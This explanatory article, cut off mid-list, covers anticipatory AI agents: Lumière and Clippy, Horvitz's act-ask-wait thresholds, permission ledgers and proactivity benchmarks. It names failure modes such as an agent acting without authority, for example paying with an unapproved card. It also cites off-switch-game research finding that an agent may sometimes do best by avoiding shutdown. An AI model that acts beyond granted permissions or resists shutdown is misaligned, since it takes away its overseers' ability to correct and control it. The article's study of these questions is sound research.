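# AI agents that act before they are asked, and what would have to be true for them to work

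## What it means for an agent to act before being asked

An anticipatory agent is software that infers what a person needs and starts work on it without being asked. Researchers and companies usually call it a "proactive agent". A reactive agent starts work only when a person asks, as most AI assistants have done. In autumn 2026, OpenAI (*Introducing dots*, 2026) and Anthropic (*Introducing Claude Duet*, 2026) began offering anticipatory agents to consumers.

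Reactive agents, event-triggered automations and anticipatory agents respond differently to a cancelled flight. Suppose an airline cancels an afternoon flight at eleven the night before, while the passenger is asleep. A reactive agent does nothing until the passenger wakes up, reads the airline's email and types a request. It may then do a lot, such as compare routes, read the fare rules and book a seat. An event-triggered automation follows a rule that the passenger set up in advance, such as "if the airline changes a booking, send me a text". It sends the same text at eleven whatever the passenger's plans are. An anticipatory agent reads the airline's email, finds a six o'clock meeting in the destination city on the passenger's calendar, and concludes that the passenger probably needs another way to get there by six. It looks for seats overnight and offers two of them at breakfast. If the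 calendar showed that the meeting had moved online, it might not look for flights at all.

### Initiative is not the same as autonomy

*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) defines proactivity as anticipatory behaviour meant to address a user's needs, opportunities or problems "without an explicit request". Part of this definition comes from *Proactive Behavior of a Personal Assistive Agent* by Myers and Yorke-Smith (2007), who wanted office assistants to foresee such needs, opportunities and problems and then act on their own initiative.

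The definition leaves some doubt about the text-message rule, which also runs without anybody asking at that moment. People often call simple reminders and recommendation systems proactive, as *Proactive Systems in HCI and AI* (2026) notes, and this loose usage makes systems hard to compare. *Proactive Service Agents*, a 2026 survey by Tang, Cao and colleagues, sets four stricter conditions. The system must itself introduce something that the user's request or rule had not already settled, such as when to begin, a new subgoal or a question. It must have been able to stay silent or do something else. It must choose based on beliefs about the user's goal and the likely consequences. And it must aim at a benefit that the user would endorse or share, which would seem to rule out an unprompted advertisement. A timer and the passenger's text-message rule both fail this test, even though they act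 unprompted, because a person decided in advance when they would act and what they would do.

How long an agent works alone does not determine whether it is proactive. Suppose the passenger writes "get me to Lisbon by Friday as cheaply as you can", and the agent spends three hours unsupervised, opening dozens of pages and retrying a failed payment. The agent is still reactive, because the passenger decided that something needed doing, what it was and when to begin, and the software decided only how. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (Bui and Evangelopoulos, 2026) uses "autonomy" for the ability to act without supervision and "proactivity" for deciding, without a prompt, whether and when to act. The paper compares the public documentation of five coding agents. One ran on a developer's prompt and four on schedules or preset events, and the comparison found no documented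 way for any of them to compute how disruptive an interruption would be or to treat silence as a choice. An agent can also be proactive with little autonomy, for example by volunteering a piece of advice and then doing nothing further.

Researchers use "proactive" in different ways. *Knowing Isn't Understanding* (2026) describes a line of research that equates proactivity with the autonomous pursuit of a goal, which would make the Lisbon agent proactive after all. Researchers also differ on clarifying questions. Tang and colleagues count them as proactive when no protocol required the question and the answer can change what the agent does next, while Oh and colleagues exclude clarifying vague requests from their subject. Oh and colleagues' narrower usage fits the definition above better, because a person who gets a clarifying question has already asked for something.

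### What sets the agent off, and how far it goes

A trigger is whatever makes the agent look for work. Oh and colleagues distinguish three: a user's request, an outside event and the agent's own review. A request can lead the agent to do work the user didn't ask for. In their example, a user asks the agent to fix one error in a program, and while fixing it, the agent finds and fixes a separate defect in the same pipeline. For an outside event, they imagine a calendar notice of a research meeting in ten minutes, which prompts the agent to fetch the notes of the previous meeting and offer a recap. In their example of the agent's own review, the agent goes through an unfinished paper unprompted, notices that it lacks an evaluation with human subjects, and gathers the materials for one overnight.

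The trigger limits which needs an agent can find. An agent that runs only when an airline email arrives will not notice that the passenger's passport expires next month. Regular reviews could catch this, but each one uses computing power, and many will find nothing. An agent can also find a task and do it later. It may spot a task at noon and leave it for idle time, when the user is not working with the agent, so that the task does not compete for attention or computing power.

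Intervention depth is how far the agent goes on its own, and Oh and colleagues again distinguish three levels. At "prepare", the agent gathers the alternative flights without showing them to the passenger. At "suggest", it shows them to the passenger. At "execute", it books one without further confirmation. The same person may want different depths for different tasks. In their example, a developer lets an agent edit test code on its own but insists on reviewing changes to the application itself. If that developer starts reviewing the test edits too after a run of errors, they may have lost trust in the agent.

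These levels involve two kinds of permission. In an approval request, the agent shows the user a proposed action and waits for consent. Standing authority is permission the user gives in advance for a class of actions within stated limits, such as "rebook me whenever an airline cancels, if it costs less than $200".

### The parts such an agent needs

Most of the new agents use a language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict how a text continues. Given instructions and context, it writes an answer. By itself, it retains nothing between uses and cannot open a calendar or buy a ticket. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls it a "stateless text-completion engine". The software around the model, called the harness, supplies its tools, memory, schedule and permissions. When the model writes an instruction to search for flights, the harness runs the search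 and returns the results to the model as text.

The harness matters even more than usual for an anticipatory agent, because something has to start the model. Oh and colleagues add that the harness must keep track of unfinished work across active and idle periods, and must control whether a result stays hidden, goes to the user or takes effect. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* recommends that institutions evaluate the model and harness together. A strong model with poorly organised memory and loose permissions can be less dependable on long tasks than a weaker model in a better harness. Security also depends on the harness, according to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents*, because one overly permissive tool can undo the model's good training.

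The agent starts by observing a stream of mail, calendar entries, notifications and sometimes screenshots. Tang and colleagues point out that most moments in such a stream call for no help. The agent therefore has to pick out the moments when there is something to decide, such as when the airline's email arrives among the newsletters.

The agent can get what the email lacks from persistent memory, which is information about a person that it keeps from one session to the next and can revise. It might have stored, for instance, that this passenger refuses flights before seven in the morning. Tang and colleagues do not make memory part of the definition, because a warning about an immediate hazard may need none, and a system that searches years of records only after an instruction is still reactive. Memory also goes out of date, and the agent can mix up one person's information with another's.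 Tang and colleagues would have the agent keep track of where each item came from, how far to rely on it, how long to keep it and who may delete it.

The agent infers a need from these materials. Oh and colleagues want it to keep this guess separate from observed facts. For example, the agent may know that the passenger has allowed changes to the calendar, but only infer from behaviour that the passenger is too busy to talk. The agent can also guess the need correctly and still not know what to do. In *Proactive Computing*, Lee (2026) lists a "prediction-to-action gap" among the field's technical problems, and argues that the main challenge is to determine when, how and whether a system should act, more than to predict better. Two equally probable needs can call for different responses if the agent has a good remedy for one and only a poor or risky remedy for the other.

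In planning, the agent decides what to do about the need, when to do it, and how deeply to intervene. Doing nothing for now should be one of the options. Tang and colleagues assign silence its own value because the agent can look again and step in later. In the flight case, an agent that waits until six in the morning may learn that the airline has already found the passenger another seat.

An agent must check that it has permission before it does anything that has effects outside itself. Tang and colleagues insist that it verify permission rather than infer it from behaviour. They propose a ledger, a record of what the user has authorised, for which purposes and until when. Only a verified act of consent, change or withdrawal alters the ledger, so a passenger who accepted the last five suggestions has not thereby authorised the next one. An action must be permitted by the ledger, and the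 probability of a severe loss, given everything the agent believes about the situation, must stay below a set limit. No benefit, however large, can make up for failing either test. Where permission is unknown, the agent may still ask for it, and the new consumer products do so in at least some cases. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a dot that notices a television has become cheaper since the user bought it and starts a refund request once the user approves.

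The harness then acts, making the booking or sending the message. United Nations University advises institutions to make such steps interruptible, resumable and reversible, and warns that small errors grow over long chains of actions. A refundable fare, for example, makes a travel booking partly reversible.

Last, the agent learns from feedback, which includes being accepted, refused, corrected, undone or ignored. It gets more evidence of false alarms, in which it offers or does something unwanted, than of misses, in which it fails to act on a real need. People can refuse a poor suggestion, but when the agent stays silent, it often gets no sign of whether they needed help. Tang and colleagues warn that an agent that treats visible acceptance as its reward will come to favour the moments when people say yes easily, and may overlook others who would have benefited. They also caution that an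 agent can store every refusal in memory without getting better at choosing when to speak.

### How it can fail

An anticipatory agent can fail in five ways, each of which can occur without the others. It can act on the wrong need, for example by searching for flights when the passenger has decided to take the train. It can act at the wrong time, either waking the passenger at three in the morning with a good option or presenting that option after the last seat has gone. It can identify a real need but execute the task badly, for example by buying a ticket for the wrong date. It can misjudge the depth of help, either doing more than the passenger wanted or stopping to ask about every detail of a job the passenger had handed over. Finally, it can act without authority, for example by paying with a card that the passenger had connected only for groceries.

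Wrong depth and missing authority are easy to confuse. An agent with valid permission to rebook flights may act at the wrong depth by rebooking a trip when the passenger wanted to see the choices first, even though it has broken no rule. If it pays with the grocery card, it exceeds its authority, even if the passenger is delighted with the seat. Existing evaluations often combine such different failures into a single measure of success, which makes them hard to diagnose, according to Oh and colleagues.

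Correct work can still be unwelcome if nobody asked for it. A person who asks for something tells the agent that the need exists, that now is a suitable time, roughly what a good result would look like, and that the agent may go ahead, at least with that task. An agent that acts before being asked isn't told any of this, so it can correctly do a task that the person didn't need, didn't want done yet, or hadn't permitted.

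An unrequested draft creates work for the person, who must read and check it before relying on it. Interruptions also take time to recover from. Bui and Evangelopoulos cite research in which programmers took 10 to 15 minutes to recover during bug fixes and 30 to 60 minutes during work on architecture and security. A suggestion can also reveal how much the agent knows. In *Profoundly Proactive* (2026), the technology investor and blogger M.G. Siegler, who likes the new assistants, expects people to switch them off if they nag or if their suggestions feel "creepy". People may also mind losing the decision itself, even when it turns out well. In a study by Oh and colleagues, trust fell sharply after actions that were correct but went further than the user had allowed.

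Waiting to be asked also has drawbacks. The seats on the morning flight may sell out while the passenger sleeps, and people often do not notice a need in time to ask. Siegler describes a more ordinary obstacle, which is that an assistant that can take on anything may overwhelm people, so that they ask for nothing. An agent that waits for instructions is of little use to them, but acting on a bad guess may leave them worse off than having no agent. The question is which conditions must all hold for acting unasked to be better than waiting.

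## Microsoft's Lumière project and the Office Assistant: when to act, ask or stay silent

An agent that acts unasked first needs a sound rule for choosing whether to act, ask or stay silent. Microsoft researchers developed one in the 1990s while working on help for office software. The most famous product of that work was the animated paperclip in Microsoft Office 97, which did not follow the rule when it appeared unprompted.

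### How Lumière inferred what a user needed

Microsoft Research began the Lumière project in 1993 to infer users' intentions from their actions on screen. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) distinguishes users' goals, the tasks they are focusing on, from their needs, the information or automated actions that would make those tasks quicker or easier. Someone whose goal is to draw a chart may need no help with it.

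Before building their models, the researchers ran "Wizard of Oz" studies, in which a hidden human plays the part of the machine. People with varying experience of Excel worked through tasks in the program. The researchers told them that an experimental help system would follow their activity and sometimes guess how to help. In fact, an expert in another room watched a copy of the screen, without knowing the tasks, and typed advice that appeared on a second monitor.

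The experts could work out what users were doing, but they found it hard and were usually unsure which help would be worth giving. Bad advice distracted users, who took it seriously and often dropped what they were doing to try the feature it described. The expert then took this as confirmation of the original guess and sent more advice based on the same mistake. With practice, the experts offered advice less readily, broke it into small steps and phrased it conditionally, as in "if you are trying to do x, then...".

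The experts in the studies looked for signs that a user needed help, such as searching through menus, pausing suddenly after a burst of activity, undoing a recent action, or taking a long route to something that had a shortcut. Horvitz and colleagues put such clues into a Bayesian network, a model that links possible causes to the evidence they tend to produce, with a probability on each link. A pause is more likely if the user would welcome help, but a ringing telephone can also cause one, so the network included distraction as a rival explanation.

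Suppose, as an invented example, that users would welcome help at 5% of moments, which is odds of 1 to 19. If they are ten times as likely to search through several menus when they would welcome help as when they would not, seeing such a search raises the odds to 10 to 19, or 34%. If they are also twice as likely to pause when they would welcome help, seeing a pause as well raises the odds to 20 to 19, or 51%, provided the two clues are otherwise unrelated. If users would welcome help at only 1% of moments, the same two clues would raise the probability to only 17%.

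Lumière gave older clues less weight. Experts estimated how long each clue stayed fully informative and how quickly it then lost value, sometimes as a half-life counted in user actions. The team also needed a special version of Excel that reported clicks and keystrokes, and it wrote a small language to turn these into events such as "menu surfing".

The finished prototype covered about 40 kinds of problem. It continually updated a probability for each, and a separate probability that the user would like help at that moment. When the second probability passed a threshold set by the user, a small window opened with the most likely help topics. The window had a slider, which the team called a volume control, for raising or lowering the threshold. If the user ignored the window, it closed with a short apology, and the prototype did not offer help again until the most likely topics had changed.

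### What shipped as Clippy

The Office Assistant, whose default character was the paperclip Clippit or "Clippy", reached customers in January 1997. It could reason about up to thousands of goals in each Office program, but more shallowly than the prototype. Horvitz and colleagues report that it kept no lasting profile of users, did not account for their competence, and considered only a few of their recent, simple actions. When a user typed a question, it ignored what the user had just been doing. The Bayesian inference ran only when a user asked for help, and the Assistant did not use the probability that a user wanted help to decide when to appear.

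According to *Lumiere Project*, Horvitz's own account of the work, the character's unprompted tips came from a separate, fairly simple set of rules that the Office team added. The researchers had feared that this would distract people, and hoped that later versions would use their method instead.

The most notorious rule applied when a user started a new Word document, typed "Dear" and a name, and pressed return. The assistant then displayed a message saying that the user seemed to be writing a letter and offering help. Steven Sinofsky calls this the real mistake in *042. Clippy, The F\*cking Clown*, a chapter of his memoir about working on Office. Users who accepted the offer got a complicated series of forms with options they mostly did not use.

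The letter rule shows why Lumière treated goals and needs separately. Somebody who types "Dear Anna" is very probably writing a letter, so the rule inferred the goal correctly, but it did not estimate whether the writer wanted help. In *What Not to Do With a Paper Clip*, a 2005 Harvard Crimson article, one student said he had "learned how to write letters in grade two".

The article was about a Stanford thesis, Swartz's *Why People Hate the Paperclip*, which combined interviews of Word users with an experiment on different on-screen characters. Swartz found that a character's label, appearance and manners all affected how people responded to it. The Harvard Crimson reports that he blamed both the idea and its execution. He thought such agents should leave people feeling in control and follow human etiquette, and that Clippy did neither. He too considered the letter feature Clippy's main fault,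 though some users he studied found Clippy helpful or even entertaining.

The people who built the assistant disagree about the role of the Bayesian method. Horvitz's account implies that Office left out the part that would have made the interruptions bearable. Sinofsky says the artificial intelligence "proved inadequate at the time" because Office had so many commands that there were too many possible decisions at any moment. He also resents that the researcher behind the Bayesian work later told a magazine that Microsoft had used too little of it. Microsoft gave a third explanation in April 2001, when it announced that the next version of Office would turn the assistant off by default. A product manager said the software had become so easy to use that Clippy was no longer necessary. That was a sales message for the new version, so it is weak evidence about what went wrong with the old one.

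The case against the letter rule is the strongest of these, since Sinofsky reached it as a maker of the product and Swartz reached it from the users' side. It is much less certain that Lumière's timing would have saved Clippy. Neither Horvitz nor Sinofsky reports a trial of it with ordinary Office customers, and Sinofsky recalls that the shipped version also drew praise in early tests.

### The threshold for acting

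Two years after Clippy's release, *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) set out a general rule for software that shares the initiative with its user. The user either has a certain need or does not, and the agent either acts or does nothing, so there are four possible outcomes, each with a value to the user. The agent should act when, given what it has observed, acting has a higher expected value than doing nothing.

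Let B be the gain from acting when the need is real, compared with doing nothing. Let L be the loss from acting when it is not, again compared with doing nothing. If the need has probability p, the expected gain from acting is

pB − (1 − p)L.

This is above zero when pB is greater than (1 − p)L, which rearranges to p > L/(L + B). Horvitz calls the threshold on the right-hand side p*. If B is 10 and L is 30, p* is 0.75. The agent should then act only if it would be right more than three times in four, so it should leave the imaginary Excel user at 51% alone. Only the ratio of L to B matters, so both can be measured in minutes, dollars or any other unit.

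The threshold changes with the situation. Horvitz observes that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is deep in another task, which raises both L and the threshold. A user in a hurry loses more if the agent fails to help, which raises B and lowers the threshold. A larger screen also lowers the threshold, because an unwanted window covers less of what the user is looking at.

Horvitz tried these ideas in LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's Outlook mail and calendar program. When the user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to see the calendar or schedule something. It did this with a text classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, trained on about 500 messages that concerned scheduling and 500 that did not. If the probability was low, LookOut did nothing. If it was in the middle range, LookOut asked the user before acting. If it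 was high, LookOut worked out the date and time (so that "tomorrow" in yesterday's message meant today), opened the calendar and filled in a draft appointment for the user to correct or save.

If LookOut could not identify a day and time, it showed the most relevant week or month instead of guessing. When an agent is unsure, Horvitz recommends "doing less" but doing it correctly. A calendar open at the right week is less useful than a finished appointment, but it does little harm if nobody wanted it. If showing the calendar instead cut B from 10 to 6 and L from 30 to 2, the formula's threshold for acting would fall from 0.75 to 0.25.

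LookOut also had to time its offers well. Horvitz measured how long people looked at a message before opening the calendar, and found that they took longer with longer messages, up to a point. LookOut therefore delayed its offers according to the length of the message, and it could learn an individual user's pace.

### What a question is worth

Suppose being asked a question is a loss of 1 for the user, in the same units, and the user always answers correctly. The agent gains B if the answer is yes and avoids L if it is no, so the expected gain from asking is pB − 1. With B at 10 and L at 30, the three options compare as follows.

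| Probability of the need | Do nothing | Ask | Act | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | −0.5 | −28 | Do nothing |
| 0.50 | 0 | 4 | −10 | Ask |
| 0.90 | 0 | 8 | 6 | Ask |
| 0.98 | 0 | 8.8 | 9.2 | Act |

Asking is better than doing nothing when 10p is greater than 1, which means p is above 0.10. Acting is better than asking only when the expected loss from a wrong action, 30(1 − p), is smaller than the cost of the question, which happens when p is above about 0.967. Between those two values the agent should ask, even when p is above 0.75 and acting straight away would also do more good than harm on average.

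When L is 300, the threshold for acting without asking is about 0.997, while the threshold for asking is still 0.10. An agent that might buy a non-refundable ticket should therefore nearly always ask first.

A higher penalty for asking narrows the range of probabilities in which the agent should ask, from both ends. If the penalty is 3 and L is 30, the agent should ask only between 0.30 and 0.90, and at a penalty of 7.5 the range disappears. The penalty could well rise as the agent asks more questions, which matters for consumer agents whose users tire of approval requests.

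This result depends heavily on the assumption that people answer correctly. Suppose they approve one unwanted action in ten because they did not read the request. Asking then beats doing nothing only if the probability that they want the action is above 0.31 when L is 30, or above 0.78 when L is 300. A careless answer does the most damage with the actions that most need a question.

### Deferring to a person who can say no

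A result from AI safety research reaches the same thresholds from another direction. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a robot would have reason to let a person switch it off. Their robot tries to do what is best for the person, but it is unsure how much a planned action is worth to that person, a quantity they call U. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the person decide. Their formula for what the robot gains by deferring, Δ, compares the third option with the better of the other two:

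Δ = E[π(U)U] − max{E[U], 0}.

E is the average over everything the robot considers possible, and π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U. If the person allows exactly the actions with positive U, Δ is never negative. It is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, because the person's decision then gives the robot information it lacks.

In the calendar example, U is either a gain of B or a loss of L. If the person judges perfectly, the formula reduces to the smaller of pB and (1 − p)L. At a probability of 0.90 these are 9 and 3, so deferring is worth 3. The off-switch game has no penalty for consulting the person, but the calendar example subtracts 1 for the question. That leaves 2, which matches the difference between asking and acting in the table. Asking is the best choice only when pB and (1 − p)L both exceed 1, which gives the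 same thresholds as before, 0.10 and 0.967.

The advantage disappears if the person judges badly. If somebody answered by tossing a coin, then at 0.90 the agent would get half of the 6 it could have had by acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they derive

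Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C).

Here π′ is how steeply the chance of approval rises as the action gets better, and Pr(C) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. Deferring helps only if the first term is larger. This condition fails when approval hardly depends on how good the action is, and it can fail when the robot is nearly certain and the person makes mistakes.

That certainty may be misplaced. Suppose the true probability of a need is 0.80 and the agent believes it is 0.99. The agent estimates that asking has a benefit of 0.3 and a penalty of 1, so it acts without asking. Its true expected gain is 2, but asking would have brought 7. An agent can also be too uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more uncertainty than its evidence justified deferred more readily but produced less value, and that the loss grew with the number of actions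 it had to choose from.

A person's good judgement may not be enough to make an agent defer if the agent knows things that the person does not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that an agent helping a perfectly rational person will then sometimes do best by avoiding shutdown, and that limited communication between them can make it defer less. A travel agent program that has read the fare rules is in a mild version of this position. An agent that followed expected value alone would act without asking in all these cases, sometimes wrongly. This supports Tang and colleagues' proposal for a separate record of permissions that no expected benefit can override.

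### Where the numbers come from

Someone has to supply values for B, L, p and the burden of a question before the rule can be applied. LookOut came with default values, but users could change them or set the two thresholds directly. Lumière had a simpler control, a slider that users who felt pestered could move without thinking about utilities. A single slider suits a system that only offers help topics, but an agent that can draft a note, cancel a meeting or buy a ticket would need a different threshold for each action, because the losses differ so much. Few people are likely to set dozens of thresholds.

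The probabilities must also be calibrated, so that about nine in ten of the needs an agent rates at 0.9 are real. LookOut's could be miscalibrated because half of its training messages concerned scheduling. If only one in twenty messages in a person's real inbox does, and the classifier isn't corrected for the difference, a message it rates at 90% has about a 32% chance of concerning scheduling. Rare needs therefore produce many false alarms, as a later test on real computer use confirms.

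High thresholds are especially hard to check. When L is 300, an agent can act without asking only if it is wrong less than once in 300 times. To be 95% confident of that, you would have to see it get about 900 cases right in a row. Hardly any user will give an agent that many chances at one kind of serious action.

Newer systems do try to estimate these probabilities. *PRISM* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) estimates both the probability that a need exists and the probability that the user would accept help with it, a distinction the letter rule missed. The system moves on to slower, more compute-intensive reasoning only when these estimates justify it. *PRISM* reduced false alarms by 22.78% compared with strong alternatives on ProactiveBench, a benchmark for proactive agents. This result does not establish how much harm a false alarm does to a person at work.

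Researchers have long tried to measure the cost of interrupting people. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* describes Microsoft's Notification Platform, which assigned a dollar value to each incoming message and weighed it against that cost. *Learning and Reasoning About Interruption* introduced models that learned from data to predict the cost of interrupting a particular person. According to An's 2026 survey, *When Should the Agent Speak?*, work of this kind between 1999 and 2017 treated the cost rigorously, but the software of the time could do little with the results. The proactive agents of 2024 to 2026 are capable, but their developers have rediscovered the cost only in parts, such as a penalty for false alarms or a measure of mental load, and nobody has combined them.

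Evaluation is the main obstacle, according to An, because open-ended assistance has no shared, validated measure of benefit. Benefit is easier to measure for health apps on phones. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (2026) analyses a trial in which an app decided at random, at each scheduled time, whether to send a prompt about toothbrushing, and researchers recorded when people brushed. This let researchers estimate the effect of a prompt. It also revealed bad timing. Only 1,808 of the 3,319 periods with a prompt included any brushing, and when brushing followed a prompt, it came 2.2 hours later on average. When an assistant prepares an unrequested briefing, researchers have no event like brushing to count.

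Human judgements of timing can fill part of the gap. *FLUID* (2026) gives each piece of help its own window, which opens at the first sign of need and closes when the help is no longer useful. It tests these windows and a graded timing score against people's preferences. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) compares models with ordinary people at choosing when to join a group chat, where the models tend to speak too early. Such studies can show when an intervention seems well timed, but not how much it helps.

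Horvitz was still working on the problem in 2026. *Great! The Next Step Is* (Andrist, Bohus and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, studied an assistant that uses a headset to guide people through physical tasks, such as binding a notebook. The original assistant waited for the user to say that a step was finished. Using recordings of 1,179 steps, the team tested whether AI models could recognise when a step was finished, so that the assistant could give the next instruction unprompted. They measured how often a model would have moved on at the wrong moment, and what share of the possible time savings it would have achieved.

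Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro saved the most time, 45.3% of what was possible, when it checked video of the task every second. It was also the most accurate on individual checks, at 82.6%. But it would have moved on wrongly in 47.9% of steps, because the assistant acts on the first "yes", even if it is mistaken. When the same model estimated how long a step would take and waited that long before looking again, it saved less time, 31.9%, but moved on wrongly in only 11.0% of steps. Few of the other combinations of model and method beat a timer set to an expert's speed plus a few seconds. The team left out slower reasoning models, and newer ones may well do better.

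Whether the video method's extra time savings justify about 37 more wrong instructions per hundred steps depends on L, the loss in seconds from each wrong instruction. Andrist and colleagues don't estimate L, though they call such errors the most harmful kind because they can confuse people or spoil the task. They also leave open when the assistant should move on, when it should ask "are you ready?" and when it should wait for more evidence. Horvitz's 1999 equations can be used to make that choice, but they require values that his own team still lacked 27 years later.

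## ProAgentBench: predicting from real computer use when a person wants help

Horvitz's rule requires a probability that the person wants help at a given moment. Lumière estimated it from clicks inside Excel. Researchers have since used language models to predict it from a record of everything a person has recently done on a computer. The system must decide whether the person wants help now and, if so, what help.

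### Learning from simulated users

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt in *Proactive Agent*. They recorded people's typing, clicks, clipboard contents and browsing during coding, writing and everyday tasks. This gave them 233 events for testing, but they needed many more for training, so they had OpenAI's GPT-4o generate them. GPT-4o simulated both a user doing a job and the resulting events on the user's computer, such as an email arriving or a program closing. The 6,790 simulated events and the 233 real ones make up ProactiveBench.

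The researchers also needed to know which offers of help people would accept. They had nine language models propose tasks for each event in a set, and kept five proposals per event. Three annotators then accepted or rejected each proposal, or marked that no help was needed, and the majority decided.

This produced 1,760 labelled entries. Lu and colleagues used 1,640 of them to train a reward model, which predicts human judgements and can then grade other models automatically. On the other 120, it reached an F1 score of 91.80%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. Without this training, GPT-4o was a poor judge because it approved almost everything, including every offer in the test that people had rejected as unneeded.

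The team then used the reward model to grade agents on the 233 real events. The best agent was Qwen2-7B, a small Alibaba model that the team had trained further on the simulated events. Its F1 was 66.47%, slightly above GPT-4o's 64.60%. It missed no needs (100% recall), but about half of its offers were unwanted (49.78% precision). It seems to have offered help at nearly every opportunity.

Two remedies for unwanted offers each had a drawback. Letting GPT-4o propose three tasks at once cut the share of unwanted offers from 52% to 36%, because only one of the three had to be acceptable, but it would give the user three proposals to read. When GPT-4o received the reward model's judgment of a draft before making an offer, it often offered nothing, and its recall fell from 98% to 57%.

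### A month of real computer use

*ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used real users instead of simulated ones. The volunteers, mostly university students, spent a month running a program that took a screenshot every second and logged the names of applications and windows. Automatic filters removed sensitive material, and volunteers could delete anything else, so the data probably underrepresent private activities. The dataset contains more than 500 hours of activity from 17 people, divided into 28,528 events, each a continuous stretch of work in one window.

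The benchmark counts a person as needing help when they turn to an AI model. Another model, Qwen3-VL-Plus, identified 7,222 such events from the screenshots, about a quarter of all events. People were looking up information in 35% of them and asking general knowledge questions in 20%. Data analysis and coding made up about 9% each.

This label improves on an annotator's guess because the person did seek help. The moments when people didn't seek help are harder to label with certainty. *The Frustrometer* (2026), a study that used body sensors to detect when people were stuck on data visualisation tasks, notes that its researchers could only be sure participants needed help when they asked for a hint. Some of the students in ProAgentBench may have struggled without opening a chatbot, and the benchmark would penalise an agent for predicting that they needed help. Others who did open one may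 not have wanted an agent to speak first.

The main test gave six models the previous five minutes of a person's activity. Each model had to predict whether the person needed help, which of 16 types of help they needed, and what they would ask. The table gives the models' scores, in per cent, when they answered directly.

| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Correct type of help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
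| GPT-4o-mini | 54.9 | 52.7 | 96.2 | 68.1 | 28.4 |
| Qwen3-Max | 59.3 | 55.5 | 93.4 | 69.7 | 36.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.4 | 60.8 | 81.1 | 69.5 | 36.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 53.0 | 51.6 | 97.0 | 67.4 | 37.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.3 | 54.7 | 85.7 | 66.7 | 32.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 51.7 | 50.9 | 94.4 | 66.1 | 35.3 |

These scores are weaker than they look. They imply that people sought help at half of the test moments, so an agent that always offered help would have a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 66.7%. No model in the table beats that F1 by more than three points. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the most accurate, but its scores imply that it offered help at about 52% of the moments when people weren't seeking it. Tang and colleagues deliberately made the test hard. For the moments when people weren't seeking help, they chose ones that resembled the moments when people were, and left out easy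 ones such as an idle screen.

The models did no better at predicting what help people wanted. The highest score for the type of help was 37.1%. If the test moments have the same mix as the whole dataset, a program that always answered "looking up information" would score about 35%. The questions the models predicted were also unlike the real ones, with an average similarity below 0.29 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

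Asking the models to reason step by step before answering had mixed effects. It cut the recall of Qwen3-VL-8B from 94.4% to 17.1%. In one case, a person was browsing with several tabs open. When a model answered directly, it correctly predicted that the person didn't need help. When it reasoned first, it inferred that so many tabs might cause "information overload" and wrongly predicted that the person needed help finding something.

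Data on past behaviour improved predictions more. When the models also received a summary of how often people had sought help in each application, and for what, their average accuracy rose from 53.7% to 60.1%.

### What the simulated users had hidden

Real people ask for help in bursts. They may put several questions to a chatbot within a few minutes and then none for hours. The researchers measured this with a burstiness score,

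B = (σ − μ)/(σ + μ),

where μ is the average gap between requests and σ is the standard deviation of the gaps. B is −1 if the requests are evenly spaced, about 0 if they come at random, and close to 1 if they come in tight clusters with long gaps between them. The students' requests had a score of 0.787. When a language model played the user and decided at the same points in time whether to ask for help, the score was only 0.166. An agent trained on such a simulation would not learn that one request makes another soon afterwards much more likely.

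Tang and colleagues then trained models on either 741 real examples or the same number of synthetic ones. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy was 57.3% before this training, 62.1% after training on synthetic examples and 74.0% after training on real ones. Its recall hardly changed, at 86% to 87%, so the improvement came from staying silent more often when help wasn't wanted. With equal numbers of moments when help was wanted and when it wasn't, Llama's precision and recall imply that it offered help in 71% of the latter before training, 62% after training on synthetic examples and somewhat more than a third after training on real ones.

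The comparison somewhat favours real data, because the real training examples came from the same collection of recordings as the test. Part of the gain may be specific to these students and their software. A test on new people would show how much of the gain applies to others.

Recordings can also supply training data without anyone labelling what people need. In *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict what a person would do next, and checked the predictions against what the person then did. They used a month of phone activity from 20 people, 1,800 hours in total. An AI judge rated 17.1% of the predicted action sequences as a good match, and 26% among the most confident predictions. These are respectable results given how many things a person might do next. But as Clippy's letter rule showed, an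 agent can correctly predict what someone is about to do without being able to predict whether they want help with it.

### Needs that people imply in conversation

People also reveal needs in what they say. *ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 16 AI models notice needs that a user implies but never states. It grades a model's replies at 624 turns, called "trigger points", across 198 conversations.

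All the users are simulated. One language model plans each conversation and reveals at most one main detail about the user's circumstances per message. Another writes the messages in one of 24 styles, which range from terse to chatty and include some hostile ones. Before the tested model answers at each trigger point, the planner writes down what a good reply must achieve. The tested model receives only the conversation, and GPT-5.4 grades its reply.

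The benchmark has three types of trigger point:

- **Emergent** needs follow from a single detail early in the conversation. One user asks what belongs in a design review package for a small streetscape, and mentions that the coordinator is away this week. A good reply also warns that the missing coordination work could delay the next stage.
- **Critical** needs follow from several details together. In one scenario, a shop worker wants a summary of recent till and waste figures, has a meeting with the manager next week, and has been solving problems at the till without the manager's help. Together these suggest that the worker could ask for more responsibility.
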